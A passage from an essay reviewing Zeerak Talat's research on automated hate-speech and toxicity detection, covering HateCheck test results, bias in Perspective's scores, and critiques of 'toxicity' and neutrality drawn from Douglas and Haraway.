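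Annotators' toxicity ratings also vary with their beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reported that more conservative annotators, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. These are associations, but they suggest that the choice of annotators can lead a filter to flag more of Black users' ordinary posts and miss more of the abuse against them.

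### Testing one ability at a time

An average score can hide such failures. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which Talat co-wrote, borrowed a method from software engineering that tests one function of a program at a time. To decide what to test, the team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Most of the interviewees had been targets of online hate. Several complained that moderation systems penalised people who quoted a hateful remark to challenge it.

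The team wrote short texts for 29 tests. Eighteen cover forms of hate, and eleven cover acceptable posts that resemble hate, often with only a word or two changed, such as "I love immigrants" against "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked each text, and 3,728 texts remained after the team removed doubtful cases. Agreement between annotators was very high, with a multi-annotator kappa of 0.93.

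They tested four models. Two were versions of BERT, a Google language model, which they had trained further on the 2017 dataset and on Founta's. The other two were commercial products, Perspective from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw and SiftNinja from the company Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of texts that each model classified correctly.

| Texts | BERT, 2017 data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
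|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful texts | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Quoting hate to denounce it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Denouncing hate without a direct quotation | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |

Perspective detected the most hate, but it also flagged about five in six of the texts that opposed hate. SiftNinja flagged fewer of those texts, largely because it flagged few texts of any kind. Yet all four models, including SiftNinja, wrongly flagged more than half of the reclaimed slurs.

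The results for individual slurs complicate the criticism of the 2017 dataset. For this test, Röttger and colleagues counted the dataset's middle label, "offensive", as acceptable. The BERT model trained on it correctly accepted about 90% of the 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word, while the other three models accepted none. The middle label worked as its creators had intended, at least for that word. But the same model flagged all 47 reclaimed uses of "queer" and two other homophobic slurs.

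People also mistake opposition to hate for hate. In the 2017 dataset, a Twitter user asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" name of the Redskins, an American football team, and crowd workers labelled the tweet as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues suspected that workers had skimmed the tweets for offensive words.

HateCheck's creators stressed that it can expose a model's weaknesses but can't prove that the model is good. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and they tested single English texts without the surrounding conversation. Real cases are often less clear than the test cases. A boast that includes a reclaimed slur looks friendly in isolation, but its meaning may depend on who says it.

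### Two attempts to restore the speaker

In the thesis, Talat tried to give models some information about what a speaker feels or intends. One approach used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that assigns about 6,400 words to 92 categories. The word "cried", for example, falls under sadness, negative emotion, emotion in general, verbs and the past. Talat replaced each word in a post with its combination of categories. According to slides for a June 2021 talk, this reduced the vocabulary of a large collection of Wikipedia comments from 95,710 items to 1,022. The simplest neural network trained on those comments shrank from 27 million adjustable parameters to 169,000.

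Using LIWC, a dictionary that groups words into categories, should make it harder for a model to memorise topics, such as the sports words that misled classifiers trained on Talat and Hovy's tweets. Talat trained three types of neural network on five datasets, tested them on data from the same source and from the other sources, and concluded that LIWC can improve results on both.

In an example from the same talk, a character in the film *Human Traffic* says "Fucking nice one bruva!" as friendly praise. LIWC assigns the first word to anger, swearing and negative emotion, and "nice" to positive emotion, but has no entry for "bruva". A model that receives only these categories gets a signal of anger from a compliment and loses the word that most clearly marks it as friendly. The dictionary describes the usual associations of words, which may differ from what this speaker feels. It is also tied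 to English, as were the thesis's experiments.

The other approach returned to multi-task learning. The main task was to detect hate speech, offensive language or toxicity. The additional tasks included other abuse datasets and three that had nothing to do with abuse:

- detecting sarcasm, with 6,520 posts from online debates, half of them sarcastic;
- telling arguments based on facts from arguments based on feelings, with 5,848 posts;
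- recognising moral sentiments such as care, loyalty or betrayal, with 35,108 tweets.

A model also trained to detect sarcasm might rely less on a post's literal meaning. Talat reported that training on a variety of such additional tasks could improve abuse detection. However, annotators had judged sarcasm from written exchanges, so the model learned from their guesses about intent.

Better scores in these experiments don't show that the models wrongly flag fewer people. One of the main datasets was the 2017 collection, so a model could score lower for correctly recognising a friendly use of the n-word. To learn whether either approach helps speakers of African American English, researchers would need test posts labelled by people who know the dialect.

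### The cost of missing abuse

A platform could reduce false positives by flagging less, but marginalised users would also bear some of the resulting harm. When a filter misses racist abuse, Black users often have to read it. SiftNinja wrongly flagged relatively few acceptable texts in HateCheck but missed 91% of the hateful ones. Filters can also protect some groups less than others. On texts that differed only in the group they mentioned, the BERT model trained on the 2017 dataset was right 35% of the time for women and about 70% of the time for every other group. The model trained on Founta's data was right only 37% of the time for disabled people.

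In the thesis, Talat pointed out that moderators who have to read abuse at scale can suffer severe psychological harm, and reasoned that if nobody should have to endure that, researchers urgently need to build reliable tools. Annotation poses a similar difficulty. Members of a targeted group are often best at recognising coded attacks on it, but hiring them as annotators exposes them to abuse aimed at their own group.

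Exempting reclaimed words would not remove the trade-off either. If a platform always permitted the n-word, it would also protect racists who use it against Black people. Permitting it only for Black speakers would require the platform to know or guess each user's race, which raises problems of privacy and error. Moderators could also consider the surrounding conversation, but they would still have to judge the relationship between the people in it.

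The HateCheck scores date from December 2020 and January 2021 and are now out of date. Large language models have become much better at handling negation and quotation, so they should avoid many of the errors that BERT and Perspective made. Developers can also give them the conversation around a post, or tell them its likely dialect, as Sap and colleagues told their annotators. Other researchers have added dialect recognition to multi-task training and found fairer results on African American English and benefits for other texts.

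More capable models still depend on the information and instructions developers give them. A model given only a post with a reclaimed slur has to infer who wrote it and to whom. Developers also use language models to label data cheaply, so one model's misreading of a dialect can enter the next model's training data. Overall accuracy could hide these errors, as with the political personas, so a platform would need to count errors separately for each group concerned, using labels from people who understand how that group speaks.

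## Why Talat rejects toxicity and neutrality as guides to moderation

A filter that made equally few mistakes about every group would still enforce someone's idea of acceptable speech. This point became central to Talat's criticism of automated moderation from 2020 on. Talat and Nanna Bonde Thylstrup of Copenhagen Business School questioned the word "toxic". Talat also argued against the belief that data and models can be neutral, in work with Smarika Lulz, Joachim Bingel and Isabelle Augenstein.

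Thylstrup and Talat posted *Detecting 'Dirt' and 'Toxicity'* as a preprint in 2020, and Talat's April 2023 slides still listed it as forthcoming in the journal *First Monday*. Talat expanded the paper's argument in a chapter of the 2021 thesis.

### Speech as dirt

The argument starts from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who held in *Purity and Danger* (1966) that nothing is dirty in itself. People call something dirt when it does not fit how they have ordered their surroundings. In Douglas's example, it is dirty to leave cooking utensils in the bedroom, even though food itself is not dirty. When a community clears away dirt, it is therefore also deciding what belongs in the community.

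Discard Studies' *No insides on the outsides* (2019) applied this idea to commercial content moderation. It begins with a moderator in the film *The Cleaners* who says the job is to "clean up the dirt". In the thesis, Talat drew the political conclusion that if what counts as dirt depends on a system of order, what counts as "toxic" speech depends on someone's standard of clean conversation, so a platform's critics should ask whom it is cleaning up for. Calling a comment toxic makes that question easy to miss, because a poison harms the body whatever anyone thinks of it, and the metaphor makes a social judgement sound like the same kind of fact.

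American law uses the language of dirt too. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Talat quotes, protects platforms that in good faith restrict material they consider "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy" or otherwise objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. Users also try to impose their standards. In 2007, bloggers angered by pro-Muslim videos on YouTube drew up lists of videos for others to flag as promoting terrorism. In another case from the thesis, Facebook removed a picture of two men kissing in the British soap opera *EastEnders*, then apologised and reversed the decision after protests.

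Talat combines Douglas's work with that of the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who described how a reader can take a different meaning from a message than the writer put into it. A moderation system between the two adds a third interpretation, which determines whether the post stays up regardless of what the writer meant or the reader understood.

Douglas's theory helps explain why communities disagree about what to remove, but it doesn't measure how harmful a post is. Connor points out in *Smear Campaigns* that not everything out of place is dirty, and that people react strongly only when something upsets a classification they cherish. A moderator may delete a recipe posted in a chess forum because it is out of place, but nobody would call it toxic, whereas a death threat is dangerous in almost any forum. Talat's argument is about who draws the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable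 content, but they do not treat abuse as a matter of taste. They begin the thesis by citing research that links abuse to psychological harm and hate crimes.

### Two filters with different owners

Talat applied this argument to two tools. One was Perspective, which was among the commercial models in the HateCheck test. Its developer, Jigsaw, defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make you leave a discussion". Raters placed comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", and the model learned to score new text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw said the score could be read as the share of people who would find the text offensive.

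After the launch in 2017, the librarian Jessamyn West and the writer David Auerbach tried out sentences and published the scores.

| Text | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| "I am a man" | 0.20 |
| "I am a gay black woman" | 0.87 |
| "hitler was an anti-semite" | 0.70 |
| "whites and blacks are not inferior to one another" | 0.73 |
| "some races are inferior to others" | 0.18 |

Talat suggested three likely causes. Words such as "gay" and "black" probably appeared more often in the abusive training comments than in the harmless ones. The model also used word embeddings, which represent each word as numbers based on the words that appear near it in large collections of text. These embeddings contain stereotypes, and training can amplify both the stereotypes and the imbalance in the comments. When Talat tried the tool again for the thesis, after Jigsaw had promised to reduce bias, "black queer women"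 scored 0.77 and "white men are" scored 0.25.

A few sentences chosen by critics can't show how often the tool failed. Another of Talat's results complicates the pattern, because "White straight men are" scored 0.50, twice as much as the same phrase without "straight". The model may therefore have reacted to any mention of sexuality.

These are also failures by Jigsaw's own definition. Few people would leave a discussion because someone said she was a gay black woman, and 0.87 is not a believable estimate of the share who would take offence. Jigsaw could accept every example as a reason to build a better model, but a better model would not settle who "you" refers to in the definition. Black and white readers may leave a discussion over different comments, and if Jigsaw averages its raters' answers, the larger group has more influence on the score.

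The definition can also affect speech before anyone posts it, since Perspective can score a comment while its author is typing. In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) report that developers increasingly build such detectors into tools that intervene before a comment is posted, although the detectors were designed to react to published posts. If a user rewrites or abandons a comment after a warning, there is no removal for anyone to count or for the user to appeal.

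Talat's other case was Opt Out, a Firefox extension that Theresa Ingram founded and launched in March 2020. It detects misogyny in a user's own timeline and lets each user choose how much to tolerate and what happens to the posts, though the developers still define misogyny. They trained the model on several datasets with competing definitions, which reduced its accuracy and could make its decisions look random. Talat saw this inconsistency less as a technical fault than as a sign of disagreement about what counts as misogyny.

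Opt Out also had to work without context. In two of the thesis's examples, people used the same insult for women, one to talk about the coronavirus and the other to express approval. The attached pictures made the difference clear, but a text-only filter would miss it.

A personal filter suits someone tired of reading insults, but it does not stop other people from reading a threat or rumour that the person targeted has hidden. A platform would therefore still need someone to write some rules for everyone.

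### The view from nowhere

Talat drew on Donna Haraway, a feminist scholar of science, to argue against neutrality. Haraway argued in 1988 that every observer's body and social position make some things visible and obscure others. She called the pretence of seeing everything from no position the "God trick". Observers who claim to be objective in this sense deny their own viewpoint, and can then dismiss other people's knowledge as merely personal. Talat calls presenting a judgement as if it came from no position "disembodiment".

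In *Disembodied Machine Learning*, Talat and colleagues located the trick in three parts of the development process:

- The designer chooses methods and applies them to other people's data, so the designer's own viewpoint shapes the technology.
- The data consist of speech that someone has removed from its context, often with labels from outsiders who may not know how others will use their work.
- The model is limited to the positions present in its training data, and treats those as all there is to know.

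Their example from abuse detection is the n-word. Someone who considers only its use as an insult treats a view often held by white people as universal.

Other examples come from tasks that seem less political. English "doctor" and "nurse" do not specify gender, but translation systems have typically rendered them in German as *Arzt*, a male doctor, and *Krankenschwester*, a female nurse. Each translation is right in some contexts, but most training and evaluation methods rely on the mistaken assumption that there is one correct answer. Text simplification has the same weakness, because annotators label words as difficult or easy although dyslexic readers and foreign learners struggle with different words.

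Even sorting words into nouns, verbs and other classes involves a viewpoint. The Penn Treebank tagset, the usual set of labels for English, rests on a linguistic theory built around particular kinds of text. Talat adds in the thesis that these texts were mainly financial news and American works published in 1961. The labels fit slang and other varieties of English less well.

A translation program can offer both German forms and let the user choose. But a moderator has to either remove a post or leave it up, which means choosing one interpretation.

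Talat and colleagues doubted two common remedies. More data will probably not make a model fairer unless its developers ask whose views the data contain. A more diverse team may notice discrimination sooner, but its members will not necessarily examine their own positions. Models that consider the surrounding sentence can help, but developers train them on huge amounts of text separated from its writers.

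They concluded that addressing and mitigating bias is "near-impossible", and that debiasing methods correct only a fraction of it. They argued that developers should instead acknowledge their own positions and keep asking whom their choices allow to speak and whom they penalise. Talat followed this advice in the thesis by writing in the first person and examining the choices behind their own models.

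Whether bias can be removed from a hate speech dataset depends on what "bias" means. Nobody can remove viewpoints, because every label is a judgement, but developers can reduce measurable inequalities, such as flagging more harmless posts by Black users than by white users. The argument from Haraway shows only that viewpoints cannot be removed. For measurable bias, Talat and colleagues cite a study by Gonen and Goldberg, in which attempts to remove gender bias from word embeddings left enough traces to reconstruct it. That is a good reason to distrust those methods, but it does not prove that all methods fail.

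In a harsher claim in the thesis, Talat wrote that the race for state-of-the-art moderation models is also a race towards "state-of-the-art white supremacy", a phrase they credit to Chris Dancy. As evidence, they cited disproportionate error rates for speakers of African American English in Davidson's study of five datasets, although the study counted flags, not errors. Its results are a serious warning sign, but they do not support so sweeping a charge on their own.

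### How the argument developed

In 2016, Talat still hoped to reduce subjectivity when comparing activists' labels with those of crowd workers. In the thesis, Talat later described that comparison as a proposal to accept bias as inevitable and deliberately steer the data towards a chosen position. This is a generous reading of the earlier paper. It fits Talat's preference for the activists' labels better than it fits the reason Talat gave, which was that the activists were experts.

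Slides from Talat's talks help date the change, although they are only outlines. The February 2020 slides already mentioned the God trick, but their list of remedies still included methods for reducing bias, alongside "new metaphors". Talat also asked in those slides whether anyone should impose norms on any community. In the October 2020 slides, Talat went further and called moderation technology "vehicles of oppression". Talat also noted there that annotation equals truth "to the model".

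By June 2021, Talat was presenting the two lines of work together. The slides for a talk that month had one part on "Moderating Pollution" and another on "The Ghost in the Model", which listed the designer, the annotation process, data selection and modelling. In the talk's abstract, Talat included themself in the criticism, writing that "we", the field's practitioners and researchers, are complicit in reproducing dominant ideals and obscuring them.

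Talat put the pollution argument most bluntly in the April 2023 talk at MBZUAI. On one slide, Talat asked who can determine what is "dirty", answered "Those who impose structure on others", and said that to be sanitised is to be made invisible. Talat had evidently not given up on building classifiers, however. Under the heading "Action from Hopelessness", Talat then presented results from a hate speech detector built with federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place.

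Talat opened the November 2023 talk *The Modern Prometheuses* with Douglas's remark that ideas about purifying impose a system on "an inherently untidy experience". The slides also covered attempts to sort people outside moderation, including composite photographs in the style of Francis Galton and software that supposedly detects sexual orientation.

### Choosing between viewpoints

Some datasets are better than others, even though every dataset has a viewpoint. People who speak a dialect are better placed than outsiders to label posts written in it, although they have a viewpoint too. Talat and colleagues could accept this, because they follow Haraway in arguing that particular positions reveal things that a supposedly universal one hides. That is a reason to prefer annotators who know the speech they are labelling. Talat and colleagues also tell designers to consider whose experiences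 they must include to give marginalised groups a voice. *Subjective Isms?*, which Talat co-wrote later, argues more directly against treating all viewpoints as equal.

This gives designers a general direction but no procedure for settling disputes. For example, some gay users might want to use a reclaimed slur in a public forum, while others who remember it from assaults want it removed. Both groups are marginalised and know the word from experience. If developers state their own position, users can see where the decision came from, but that does not make it fair or give users a say in it. Developers could also openly state a prejudiced position without changing it.

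Talat proposed in the thesis that moderation tools should give up universal definitions and follow the norms of the communities that use them, on the principle that "small is beautiful". This would help groups whose ordinary speech outsiders misread. A white supremacist forum also has norms, but Talat would not defer to it, because the proposal is also meant to keep moderation aligned with "justice movements". Community norms therefore count only within limits set by a political commitment. This is consistent with the criticism of the God trick, because Haraway objects to hiding a standpoint. Still, anyone who doesn't share the political commitment will need to be given an argument for it.

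Communities also disagree internally. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities over five years and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Some of the other cases may have gone undisputed only because no second moderator looked at them. Even volunteers who know a community well can't always say what its norms require.

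Platforms often leave this uncertainty in their rules. In the thesis, Talat discusses a study they wrote with Kirtz and others, apparently *Definitely Maybe*, which their 2023 slides list as still under review. The study found that platform policies were often too ambiguous for users to know what they may post. Twitter, for example, prohibited a "direct attack" on people for belonging to a group but did not make clear what that covered. Classifiers need more specific instructions, so annotators have to fill the gaps with their own unstated interpretations.

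Large language models can fill those gaps without any annotators. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe the risk when such a model applies only one meaning of a term that has several, such as "hate speech" or "incitement". The result is close to what Talat feared from Hall's extra reader. The model's fluent answer can hide that people still disagree about the term.

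### Can "toxicity" be a useful term?

Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie share Talat's distrust of the toxicity metaphor. In *Health and toxicity in content moderation* (2023), they traced its economic and political history, its use by cultural elites over two decades, and its everyday use by volunteer moderators, and found that it often serves to sidestep the hardest problems of democratic governance. They focus on how talk of health and toxicity justifies removing content. Talat makes the more specific charge that current definitions of toxicity are rooted in racism and patriarchy. Supporting that charge requires evidence about whose speech the tools remove.

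Someone who wants to keep the term could drop the medical associations and define toxicity as a breach of the norms of a particular conversation. Moderators could write those norms down, and users could check a decision against them. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that people can apply such rules consistently if they are detailed. If Talat's objection were only that "toxic" is too vague, better guidelines would answer it.

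A forum can apply its rules consistently and still favour one group's manners. If it bans swearing, it may remove a friendly greeting between people who swear all the time and keep a politely worded claim that some races are inferior. Its owners could add a rule against racism, but they would then have to define racism and again decide whose standards to use. How much this matters depends partly on the penalty. A prompt to reconsider a comment leaves its author free to post it, whereas a ban enforces the forum's norms on people who may have had no part in setting them.
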